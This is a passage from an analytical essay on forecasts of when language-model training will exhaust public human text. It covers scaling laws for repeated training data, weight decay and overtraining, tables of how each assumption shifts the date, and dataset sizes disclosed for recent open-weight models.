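Villalobos and colleagues probably took their range of 3 to 15 for the maximum gain from these two values of R₀. Strictly, the ceilings are one higher, because the first pass counts too. Their reduced limit of 5 corresponds to about 5.6 passes in the preferred version, and their middle value of 3 to about 3.1 passes. If R₀ is 2.9, no number of passes would produce a gain of 5.

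The largest direct test fits the middle value well. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion fresh tokens, and another of the same size on four passes over 44 billion. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. Under the formula's constants, this difference means that the four passes had roughly the same effect as one pass over 3.4 times as much unique text. The researchers also tested a smaller model on benchmark tasks and found no significant drop in scores for up to about four passes.

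### When extra passes do harm

Under this law, repeating text can stop helping a model but can never make it worse. But real models can overfit, meaning they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including one with 44 passes, and left most of these runs out when fitting the law.

Lovelace and colleagues include the harm directly. They count every repeated token as fresh in the Chinchilla formula, then add a penalty for overfitting:

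P·R·N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and the number of parameters per unique token. This one-constant version explains 94% of the variation in loss among models trained on repeated text in the published runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, compared with 84% to 87% for the earlier laws.

The researchers also trained the model that each law recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ordinary Chinchilla formula recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, which gave a perplexity of 20.4 (lower is better). The law of Muennighoff and colleagues recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave 19.3. A fuller version of the researchers' own law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 17.7.

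This reverses the 2023 study's advice to increase the number of passes faster than the number of parameters as computation grows. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to Hoffmann's published results instead of to their own single-pass runs. With refitted constants, the older law also favours larger models. Muennighoff and colleagues had supported their advice with a direct comparison, in which a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla choice reached a lower loss on repeated text. At that budget, the refitted constants favour a model smaller than the Chinchilla choice even without repetition, so repetition may have had little to do with the result.

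Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how soon repeating text begins to harm training. They gave models of different sizes the same billion unique tokens. The loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters and after about four for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number of passes on web pages stayed near four at every size. After 12 passes, models trained on web pages still did better than after one pass, but models trained on code did worse. Repeating each portion many times in a row did much more damage than going through the whole dataset repeatedly.

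The price of text could also change the best number of passes. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposes another formula that allows for overfitting and fits it to five published sets of language-model runs. Under this formula, the best dataset gets smaller and the best number of passes rises as text becomes more expensive. If new text is expensive, a developer could therefore repeat more of the text it has before giving up on overtraining.

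### Getting more from a fixed dataset

Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and the other repetition experiments mostly used the usual setting of 0.1. Stronger weight decay makes repetition much less harmful. Lovelace and colleagues found that a setting of 1.0 cut their overfitting constant by about 70%, although it made models slightly worse when no text was repeated.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation. With ordinary settings, loss eventually rose as they added passes over the text or parameters, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With the tuned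 settings, loss fell steadily as models grew, up to the largest, which was 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text.

They got a further gain from ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. To express the gains as an amount of text, they estimated how much more data the ordinary approach would have needed to reach the same loss. The ordinary approach already used the best number of passes over the data, so these gains are in addition to those from repeating the data.

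| Approach | Best model trained | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight decay | 2.09 times the data | 2.29 times |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times the data | 5.17 times |

The last column is an extrapolation to models and ensembles of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains, which they expect to persist with more text. They also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size.

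Taken at face value, the results imply that tuned weight decay would double the effective stock. But the method requires a lot of computation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model had seven parameters for every unique token and made eight passes over the data. Training with the same ratio and number of passes on 100 trillion unique tokens, the forecast's middle estimate of usable text, would take about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is nearly 70 times the computation at the point when the stock is fully used. Developers could apply a milder form of the method sooner, but the full gain would come only well after the forecast date.

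Some researchers have proposed diffusion language models as another way to get more from repeated text. These models learn to fill in words hidden at random throughout a passage, instead of predicting the next word. Two studies in 2025 reported that they beat ordinary models when unique text was scarce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced that result with 100 million unique tokens and ordinary weight decay. The diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60, and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two kinds of model are about equal. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from training the ordinary model with too little weight decay.

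Hiding words seems to help a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random words hidden, while keeping the strong weight decay. They estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The method also takes more computation per token.

### From small experiments to a full-use run

Even the 8.7-billion-parameter test of repetition used only about 10²² FLOP. The forecast run that uses all public text would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, five million times as much. The gap in model size depends on overtraining. A compute-optimal model trained on 400 trillion tokens would be about 2,300 times larger than the one in the test, but a model overtrained a hundredfold on the same number of tokens would have 200 billion parameters, making it only 23 times larger.

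Whether this gap matters depends on which law is right. In the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, the harm from repetition depends on the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, so it stays the same when both grow together. Qin and colleagues find instead that the ceiling on repetition falls as models and datasets grow. In their fit, R₀ is not a constant but is proportional to

(U/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41)

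For a compute-optimal model of 20 trillion parameters with 100 trillion unique tokens, this gives an R₀ of about 0.1. Repeating the text without limit would then add only a tenth to its value, so the effective stock would be about 110 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion.

That prediction extrapolates a fit from models with at most 600 million parameters to one more than 30,000 times larger, so it deserves little weight. At the size of the 8.7-billion-parameter test, four passes are worth 2.7 times the unique text under the same fit, while the measured loss implies 3.4 times. Although the two studies used different text and settings, the comparison suggests that the fit underestimates the value of repetition even at a scale researchers have tested. Repetition may still lose value at larger scales, but nobody has published a controlled test with hundreds of billions of parameters.

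Developers could also do much less tuning for a full-use run. Kim and colleagues searched for the best settings separately at each model size. Between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the best weight decay rose fourfold and the best number of passes halved. A developer could do only one run at full scale, so it would have to extrapolate those settings from smaller runs. Too many passes or too little weight decay could eliminate much of the benefit seen in the small experiments.

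### Whether overtrained models gain less from repetition

The forecast treats the multiplier for repeated text and the overtraining factor as independent, but they may not be. A heavily overtrained model has few parameters and has already been trained on a lot of text, so another pass over the same text might not improve it much.

The scaling law of Muennighoff and colleagues supports only part of that argument. In their formula, three more passes over the data cut reducible loss by about 18% for a model first trained for one pass on 20 tokens per parameter. For a model first trained for one pass on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the cut is only 6%, because most of its remaining loss comes from having too few parameters. But the same amount of fresh text would cut the two models' reducible loss by 19% and 6%. The multiplier compares repeated text with fresh text, and for both models four passes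 have the same effect as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text.

Most of the newer evidence suggests that repetition is worth more to an overtrained model. In the one-constant law of Lovelace and colleagues, a model a hundredth the size has a hundredth of the overfitting penalty for the same amount of unique text. Chai and Xiong compared repeated and fresh text directly, at up to 300 tokens seen per parameter. Repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and after about ten at 300. At those points, the text was worth 3 and 5.5 times its unique size in fresh text. In the fit of Qin and colleagues, overtraining has almost no effect on the value of repetition, because the two exponents nearly cancel when the unique text is held constant.

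Chai and Xiong attribute part of their disagreement with Qin and colleagues to a difference in method. They estimated the value of repeated text from measured losses, whereas Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula, which can turn a small error in loss into a large error in that value. Chai and Xiong's models had at most 361 million parameters in this comparison, and the lack of weight decay may have exaggerated the differences.

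If their result holds for large models, overtraining brings the date of full use forward by less than the forecast assumes. Going from 20 to 300 tokens per parameter raises k from 1 to 15, which would cut the computation at full use to a fifteenth if the effective stock stayed the same. If the multiplier also rises from 3 to 5.5, the effective stock grows by a factor of 1.8. Because the computation depends on the square of the stock, it then falls only to between a quarter and a fifth of its original value. Developers would have to make about ten passes over their text to get this larger effective stock.

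## How far each assumption moves the date

Villalobos and colleagues project that language-model training will use all public human text in 2028 if training is compute-optimal, in 2027 if models are overtrained fivefold, and in 2025 if they are overtrained hundredfold. A short formula reproduces the gaps between these dates and shows how much the other inputs matter.

### A one-off rise in overtraining

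Suppose that the largest dataset now holds D₀ tokens and grows by g orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, while an effective stock of S₀ tokens grows by s. The gap between them is log₁₀(S₀/D₀), and it closes at a rate of g − s. Full use therefore comes after

t = log₁₀(S₀/D₀) / (g − s) years

Overtraining by a factor k at fixed computation multiplies the dataset by √k, which narrows the gap by ½·log₁₀(k). The date moves forward by

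½·log₁₀(k) / (g − s) years

Training datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and the stock of public human text grows by 5%, or 0.02 OOM, so the gap between them closes by 0.36 OOM a year. Fivefold overtraining narrows the gap by 0.35 OOM, which moves the date 1.0 year earlier. Hundredfold overtraining narrows it by 1 OOM, which moves the date 2.8 years earlier. Subtracting these from 2028 gives 2027 and early 2025, which match the published dates.

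A change in the stock moves the date twice as far as the same proportional change in k, because k enters the formula as a square root. Doubling the stock delays full use by ten months, and doubling k brings it forward by five. Overtraining by a factor of 100 has the same effect as shrinking the stock to a tenth. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that adding private messages would enlarge the stock by half and delay a shortage by less than a year; the formula gives a delay of six months.

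The shift also depends on how fast datasets are growing. Hundredfold overtraining moves the date by 4.0 years if datasets grow by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, the low end of the historical range, and by 2.2 years if they grow by 0.48, the high end.

### A ratio that keeps rising

The formula assumes that developers raise k once and then hold it there. If k instead grows by a factor m every year, while computation grows as before, datasets grow faster by

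½·log₁₀(m) OOM a year

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the growth in training tokens per active parameter at a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, for models whose parameters anyone can download. If computation grows fivefold a year, compute-optimal datasets grow by 0.35 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The rising ratio of tokens to parameters would add 0.25 OOM, so datasets would grow by 0.60 OOM a year, or a factor of 3.9.

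A one-time rise in the ratio of training tokens to parameters brings the date forward by the same number of years whatever the size of the stock, but a continuing rise has more effect on a larger stock because the ratio has longer to grow. For example, assume that computation grows fivefold a year from a compute-optimal run the size of Grok 4 in July 2025. If the ratio then rises 3.1-fold a year, full use comes 1.1 years sooner for a stock that held 300 trillion tokens in 2024, and 1.8 years sooner for one that held 1,000 trillion.

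Tokens per parameter probably grow more slowly than 3.1 times a year in the runs that set the date. The 3.1 figure covers open models of many sizes, and it counts only active parameters, so part of the rise comes from developers switching to mixture-of-experts designs. The historical growth in dataset size, 0.38 OOM a year, suggests that tokens per parameter rise by only 15% a year if training computation grows fivefold annually, or by 44% if it grows fourfold. A 3.1-fold annual rise also couldn't last long, because it would take k from 1 to 100 in about four years.

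### Changing one input at a time

The table below is a new calculation, not one of the group's published results. The baseline starts in April 2024 with Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens and an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens (100 trillion unique tokens, times 3 for repeated passes). Datasets grow by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, the stock grows by 5% a year, and developers overtrain no more than the trend already includes. Each row changes one of these inputs. Dates are in decimal years, so 2027.9 means late 2027.

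| Input changed | New value | Full use | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 2027.9 | – |
| Effective stock in 2024 | 100 trillion | 2026.6 | −1.3 |
| | 400 trillion | 2028.3 | +0.3 |
| | 1,000 trillion | 2029.4 | +1.5 |
| Dataset growth | 0.27 OOM a year | 2029.5 | +1.6 |
| | 0.48 OOM a year | 2027.1 | −0.8 |
| Stock growth | 0% a year | 2027.7 | −0.2 |
| | 10% a year | 2028.1 | +0.2 |
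| Repetition | 1 pass | 2026.6 | −1.3 |
| | 5 passes | 2028.4 | +0.5 |
| Extra overtraining | k = 5 | 2027.0 | −1.0 |
| | k = 10 | 2026.5 | −1.4 |
| | k = 100 | 2025.1 | −2.8 |

If the stock is 1,000 trillion tokens, it is 66.7 times the size of the 15-trillion-token dataset, a gap of 1.82 orders of magnitude (OOM). At 0.359 OOM a year from April 2024, the gap closes in 5.1 years, in about May 2029. With slower dataset growth, the baseline gap of 1.30 OOM closes by only 0.249 OOM a year, which takes 5.2 years, until mid-2029.

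The size of the stock and the overtraining factor have the largest effects, each moving the date by 2.8 years across its range. Dataset growth comes next, at 2.4 years, followed by repetition at 1.8 and stock growth at 0.4. Overtraining drops to fourth place if 10 is a more realistic upper limit for k than 100.

The published range for the stock of text already includes repetition, so their effects on the date should not be added together. The five-pass row uses the more favourable law of Muennighoff and colleagues, in which five passes are worth 4.5 times the unique text. Under their simpler law, five passes are worth only 3.2 times the unique text, and the date stays close to the baseline. Under both laws, the first few passes add the most, so the one-pass row mainly shows how much sooner the date would come if developers never repeated text.

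Some large uncertainties about the size of the stock of text have little effect on the date. Using the lower estimate of English's share of the web makes the estimated stock 2.25 times as large but delays full use by only one year.

### Combining inputs

Errors in the stock and growth estimates can also move the date in the same direction. A stock of 100 trillion tokens with dataset growth of 0.48 orders of magnitude per year gives early 2026, while a stock of 1,000 trillion with growth of 0.27 gives mid-2031. Fivefold overtraining would move these dates to early 2025 and early 2030.

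The larger stock alone delays the date by 1.5 years and the slower growth alone by 1.6, but together they delay it by 3.7, because slower growth adds more time when datasets have further to grow. The smaller stock and faster growth together bring the date forward by 1.8 years, less than the 2.1-year sum of their separate effects. Uncertainty about the stock and dataset growth therefore extends the forecast further toward later dates than earlier ones.

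The combined dates nearly match the published interval of 2026 to 2032, but they are much less likely than the ends of that interval. The stock has a 5% chance of falling below its range and a 5% chance of falling above it. For growth, each chance is 2.5%. If the two inputs are independent, the chance that both are at least as extreme as in the early combination is about one in 800, and the chance is the same for the late combination. The published interval reaches 2032 because it also allows for slower growth in computation.

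Ordinary choices of input change the estimated date. Epoch AI's later *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, also from 2024, starts from the same dataset size of 15 trillion tokens but uses a stock of about 500 trillion. Its median assumptions are that developers keep a fifth of the web's text and train on it five times, so the two adjustments cancel. Using the full stock would take about 30 times as much data and 900 times as much computation. With computation growing fourfold a year, developers would reach that point in about five years, in 2029. The larger stock accounts for about seven months of the difference from the baseline, and slower dataset growth accounts for most of the rest.

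Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) states in one passage that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027, and in another that they could do so before 2030 on current trends, especially if they overtrain. Both dates are consistent with the table. Full use before 2027 requires either a stock near 100 trillion tokens or a little more than fivefold extra overtraining, and most of the other rows fit the later date.

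### Counting overtraining twice

The overtraining rows have a flaw. They apply k to the historical trend, which already includes a large rise in tokens per parameter.

In the baseline, the largest dataset reaches about 360 trillion tokens at the end of 2027. The 2022 compute study's median projection for that time is about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By a rough calculation, a run of that size could process 360 trillion tokens only by overtraining the model, with a k of about 11. Overtraining by another factor of 5 would raise k to about 55. A factor of 100 instead of 5 would raise it above 1,000, or more than 20,000 tokens per parameter, about twice the highest ratio that Sardana and colleagues tested.

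The problem is much smaller if computation has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4. The largest run at the end of 2027 would then use about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the implied k would be about 1.5.

Villalobos and colleagues correctly apply overtraining only to the compute-based projection, but they compare the resulting dates with 2028, the median of a mixture of both projections. Their figure for three scaling policies shows full use between 2025 and 2030, and 2030 presumably belongs to the policy closest to compute-optimal training. On that reading, fivefold overtraining makes the compute-based date about three years earlier, and hundredfold overtraining makes it five years earlier. The formula gives only 1.4 and 3.9 years at the growth rate of the 2022 compute projection. Rounding to whole years explains some of the difference. The policy labelled hundredfold also reaches that level only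 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceeds it at higher compute.

The next table uses newer compute figures, which make the comparison more consistent. It applies k only to the compute-based projection, which starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and grows fivefold a year. The table treats all of that compute as pretraining and uses the same text stock as the baseline.

| Overtraining factor k | Full use | Computation at full use, FLOP |
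|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028.2 | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 5 | 2027.2 | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 2026.7 | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 100 | 2025.2 | 3 × 10²⁶ |

These dates are close to the published ones and do not count any overtraining twice. The bottom row shows when a developer first had enough computation for such a run, but not whether anyone used that much text.

The effect on the overall forecast is smaller, because overtraining should not move the historical half of the mixture. If the two halves have similar spreads and start from similar medians, moving one of them shifts the mixture's median by half as much. Fivefold overtraining would then bring the headline median of 2028 forward by about six months, to mid-2027, and hundredfold overtraining would bring it forward by about 18 months, to mid-2026.

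### Large models and small ones

The k in the compute-based projection should describe the largest training runs, and these have usually been the least overtrained. In Epoch AI's table of tokens per parameter, Meta's models show why:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 29 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 11 |
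| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 1.9 |

Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes on nearly the same amount of text. The smaller models have a high k because they have fewer parameters, not more data. A typical k for small models is therefore a poor guide to how large the biggest dataset will be. Combining it with the computation of the largest run gives a dataset size that perhaps nobody planned. Partly for this reason, Villalobos and colleagues use compute-optimal training in their main forecast, since overtraining is most expensive for the largest models.

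However, the training run that uses the most computation does not always use the most text. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, with about a fifth of the computation. A projection based only on the run with the most computation can leave out a smaller model trained on more text.

Developers could train a small model on all public human text long before the forecast date. Training 9 billion parameters on 300 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, a forum essay, considers a far longer run in which a model of that size makes 60 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which one of the large clusters of 2024 could have finished in about three months. The essay adds that developers had not trained their published small models on much more text than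 their large ones. Since developers have had enough computation to train a small model on all the text since at least 2024, the forecast estimates when using all of it becomes a sensible use of the largest compute budgets.

### Uncertainty in the best ratio

The compute-based formula uses only the number of tokens per parameter, not the optimum and k separately. A model trained on 100 tokens per parameter uses the same amount of text whether the optimum is 20 and k is 5, or the optimum is 100 and k is 1. Any error in the optimum therefore moves the date just as overtraining does.

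*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* compares estimates of how the best ratio of training tokens to parameters changes with training compute, C. If the best dataset size scales as C^b, the best ratio scales as C^(2b−1), so it stays constant only when b is 0.5. Meta measured b = 0.53 for Llama 3, which gives 41 tokens per parameter at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek measured 0.47, which gives 12, and a plot from Imbue implies about 0.59, which gives 154. None of the experiments went beyond about 10²² FLOP, and the essay concludes that the best ratio for much larger runs could be anywhere from 20 to 200.

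Mixture-of-experts models add to the uncertainty. Another essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, cites a January 2025 paper that found a model using one in eight of its parameters on each token needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. A model using one in 32 needs about six times as many. The essay multiplies the 40 tokens per parameter measured for Llama 3 by these factors to get optimal ratios of 120 and 240. At 240 tokens per active parameter, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion.

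The next table puts each ratio into the same compute-based projection as before, with no overtraining. The essays do not calculate these dates.

| Basis for the optimal ratio | Tokens per parameter | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek exponent | 12 at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falling | 2028.9 |
| Chinchilla rule | 20, constant | 2028.2 |
| Llama 3 exponent | 41 at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rising | 2027.5 |
| One in 8 parameters active | 120 per active parameter | 2027.0 |
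| One in 32 parameters active | 240 per active parameter | 2026.6 |
| Imbue exponent | 154 at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rising | 2026.4 |

The dates span two and a half years, nearly as much as the whole range for the stock, and most are earlier than the Chinchilla rule implies. The rows for sparse models are the most relevant to current models but rest on one set of experiments. Epoch AI also expected typical sparse models to use up the stock with at most a tenth of the computation dense models would need. It left this out of its estimate because researchers poorly understood the scaling laws for sparse models and efficient training might need less data.

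A forecaster can also count the same tokens twice by adopting the higher optimum for sparse models without recalculating the overtraining factor, k. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2024, trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. Its k is 20 relative to the dense optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, but 1.7 relative to the sparse optimum of 240. Multiplying 240 by a k of 20 would give 4,800 tokens per active parameter, twelve times the ratio DeepSeek used.

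### Unique tokens and tokens seen

The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues also compares quantities that treat repetition differently. The effective stock and the compute-based projection of demand include repeated passes, but the historical projection includes only unique tokens.

Repeating training data has made little difference so far. Epoch AI lists a single pass over the data for most large models released between 2022 and 2025, although some of those entries are assumptions. LLaMA-65B's training averaged 1.09 passes.

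Confusing unique tokens with total training tokens causes a larger error once developers begin to repeat their text. If a developer makes three passes over 50 trillion unique tokens, it trains on 150 trillion. That total is half the effective stock of 300 trillion, and the 50 trillion unique tokens are likewise half of the 100 trillion usable unique tokens behind that figure. But comparing the 50 trillion unique tokens with the effective stock would give only a sixth. At baseline growth, that threefold error makes full use look 1.3 years further away than it is. Comparing the 150 trillion training tokens with the 100 trillion unique tokens would wrongly suggest that the developer had already passed full use.

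Supply and demand do not match exactly even when both include repeated text, because the stock is measured by what repeated tokens are worth, while computation depends on how many tokens the model processes. Under the more favourable law of Muennighoff and colleagues, a model must process about 310 trillion tokens to get the value of 300 trillion fresh tokens from 100 trillion unique ones. Under their simpler law, it must process about 440 trillion. In that case, a run that used the whole effective stock would need almost 50% more computation than a run on 300 trillion tokens with a model of the same size, and at baseline growth datasets would take about five more months to reach 440 trillion tokens.

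## What released models show about the forecasts

Many developers of open-weight models, which the public can download, also publish how much text they used for training. Epoch AI used such figures to estimate that tokens per active parameter have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year. In their August 2025 analysis, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman also found that recent open-weight models were trained on roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

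If datasets had grown that fast from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, they would have reached about 290 trillion by December 2026, nearly the whole effective stock. The datasets developers have disclosed grew much more slowly.

### A higher ratio with the same amount of text

The table gives four prominent cases from the data that Epoch AI collected.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Per active parameter | Per total parameter |
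|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 15 |

The ratio of tokens to active parameters rose more than twelvefold from Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K2 because active parameters fell from 405 billion to 32 billion while the dataset stayed the same size. Some dense models also reached high ratios without larger datasets. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG released in July 2025, has a ratio of 438 with only 14 trillion tokens.

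The formula D = √(20kC/6) shows how the dataset can stay the same size when overtraining increases. DeepSeek-V3 was overtrained by a factor (k) of 20 relative to the Chinchilla ratio, and its training computation (C) was about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula gives 15 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported. For Llama 3.1 405B, k is 1.9 and C is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives 15.6 trillion. DeepSeek overtrained its model ten times as much as Meta did but used an eleventh of the computation, so the two differences cancel. The formula only rearranges C = 6ND, so this comparison doesn't test it, but it shows that overtraining uses up text sooner only if computation doesn't fall at the same time.

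The 3.1-fold annual growth also started from a low base. Two of the large open models of 2022, BLOOM and GLM-130B, were trained on only about 2 and 3 tokens per parameter, which made them about as undertrained as GPT-3.

### Counting active or total parameters

DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so it has 400 training tokens per active parameter and 22 per total parameter. Its successor also uses only some of its parameters on each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each mixture-of-experts layer of V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, contains 384 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to six of them, plus one further expert that processes every token. If the tokens are spread evenly, each of the 384 experts trains on one token in 64, or about 500 billion of the model's 33 trillion.

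The ratio of tokens to active parameters is the right one for calculating computation, because each token passes through only the active parameters, but it is a poor measure of how overtrained a sparse model is. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, provides an unusually direct comparison between a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion, of which about 4.7 billion are active. Both were trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model has seven times as many tokens per active parameter, but it matches the dense one or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark. Their ratios per total parameter are nearly equal, at about 610 for the sparse model and 680 for the dense one. The sparse model also has some architectural improvements that the dense one lacks, so its performance may not be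 due to sparsity alone.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) puts the compute-optimal ratio for the company's sparse designs at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. That range comes from an explanation of how Microsoft AI runs its small experiments and is less precise than a published fit, but it agrees fairly well with the 120 to 240 in *Slowdown After 2028*.

Microsoft AI trained its main model on 30 trillion tokens, or about 860 per active parameter. That is 43 times the Chinchilla ratio, but only four to nine times Microsoft AI's own optimum. The company typically trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter because it wants compact models for heavy use, which is also the motive for overtraining in the economic models. Relative to Microsoft AI's optimum, DeepSeek-V3 is overtrained only twofold to fourfold. Epoch AI's factor of 20 therefore overstates how far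 the developers of sparse models have moved from the optimum.

### The largest disclosed datasets

Some datasets have grown well beyond 15 trillion tokens since early 2025. The next table uses developers' reports and Tramel's (2026) list of open-weight models, which includes quotations from each developer. The ratios are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Year | Tokens seen, trillion | Active parameters, billion | Tokens per active parameter |
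|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 | 17 | 2,350 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 36 | 22 | 1,640 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 30.5 | 32 | 950 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 | 40 | 710 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2026 | 25 | 12 | 2,080 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 | 35 | 860 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | 49 | 670 |
| Inkling | 2026 | 45 | 41 | 1,100 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 15.1 | 24 | 640 |

The figure for Nemotron comes from Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). For GLM-5, Tramel quotes a total of 28.5 trillion tokens, while *GLM-5* (2026) describes an initial corpus of 27 trillion followed by a stage of training on longer documents. That second stage probably accounts for the difference.

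The largest disclosed total for a language model trained only on text is Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, from spring 2025. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, has the largest disclosed total overall, but its 45 trillion tokens include images, audio and video, and the company does not say how many are text. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the documentation of the model's training data. Llama 4's totals also include images and video, and Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images.

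Some of this text is synthetic, meaning that language models wrote or rewrote it. In the 22-trillion-token corpus behind K2-Horizon, about 10 trillion tokens are synthetic, which leaves about 12 trillion others. The American company Arcee trained its model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, of which 6.5 trillion are rephrased web text. If the mix contained all the synthetic tokens, about 10 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens came from other sources.

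Microsoft AI, by contrast, used no text generated by language models in pretraining and tried to remove any that its crawlers had collected. Its dataset of 30 trillion tokens is the largest here that a developer describes as entirely human-made, although some of it is licensed rather than public. DeepSeek also filtered out web pages that appeared to be generated in bulk, but does not describe its corpus as free of synthetic text.

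These totals count repeated tokens each time they are used, so they can exceed the size of the dataset. OLMo 2 32B reached 6 trillion tokens by making one and a half passes over about 4 trillion. DeepSeek describes a corpus of "more than 32T tokens" and trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, probably in about one pass, and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. Like Meta with its earlier models, DeepSeek trained two very different models on nearly the same amount of text. That amount seems to have depended more on the size of its corpus than on a target ratio for each model.

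Small models show most clearly how little computation it takes to use a lot of text. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the same 36 trillion tokens, including one with 0.6 billion parameters. Training that model used 60,000 tokens per parameter (k = 3,000) and about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half as much computation as training GPT-3.

### How the forecasts have done

The historical projection was accurate for about a year. Growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens gives 36 trillion in spring 2025, which is the size of Qwen3's dataset and slightly less than Llama 4 Scout's. For December 2026, the same trend gives 150 trillion tokens, and the published range of growth rates gives 77 to 270 trillion. Inkling's 45 trillion is below that range. In the 15 months between Llama 4 Scout and Inkling, the largest disclosed token total grew by an eighth, whereas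 the trend would have tripled it.

The compute-based projection comes closer to the actual amount of data used, but only because overtraining made up for much less computation than projected. With the median from the 2022 compute study, it gives about 55 trillion tokens for December 2026. Inkling's dataset is not far below that, but its training took only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the projected computation. Thinking Machines Lab used so much data with so little computation by training at 55 times the Chinchilla ratio. None of the models in the last table used as much training computation as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024.

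No developer has disclosed using close to all public human text in 2025, the date that Villalobos and colleagues gave for hundredfold overtraining. Their date applied only if the largest training runs were overtrained that much. Such a run needs about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the models known to have a k above 100 all come from far smaller runs. As far as anyone outside the closed laboratories can tell, the condition was not met, so the 2025 date was never really tested. The main forecast of 2028 can't be scored yet. Epoch AI said in 2025 that developers could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027. Less than a month of that period remains, and the largest disclosed dataset is about 13% of the effective stock.

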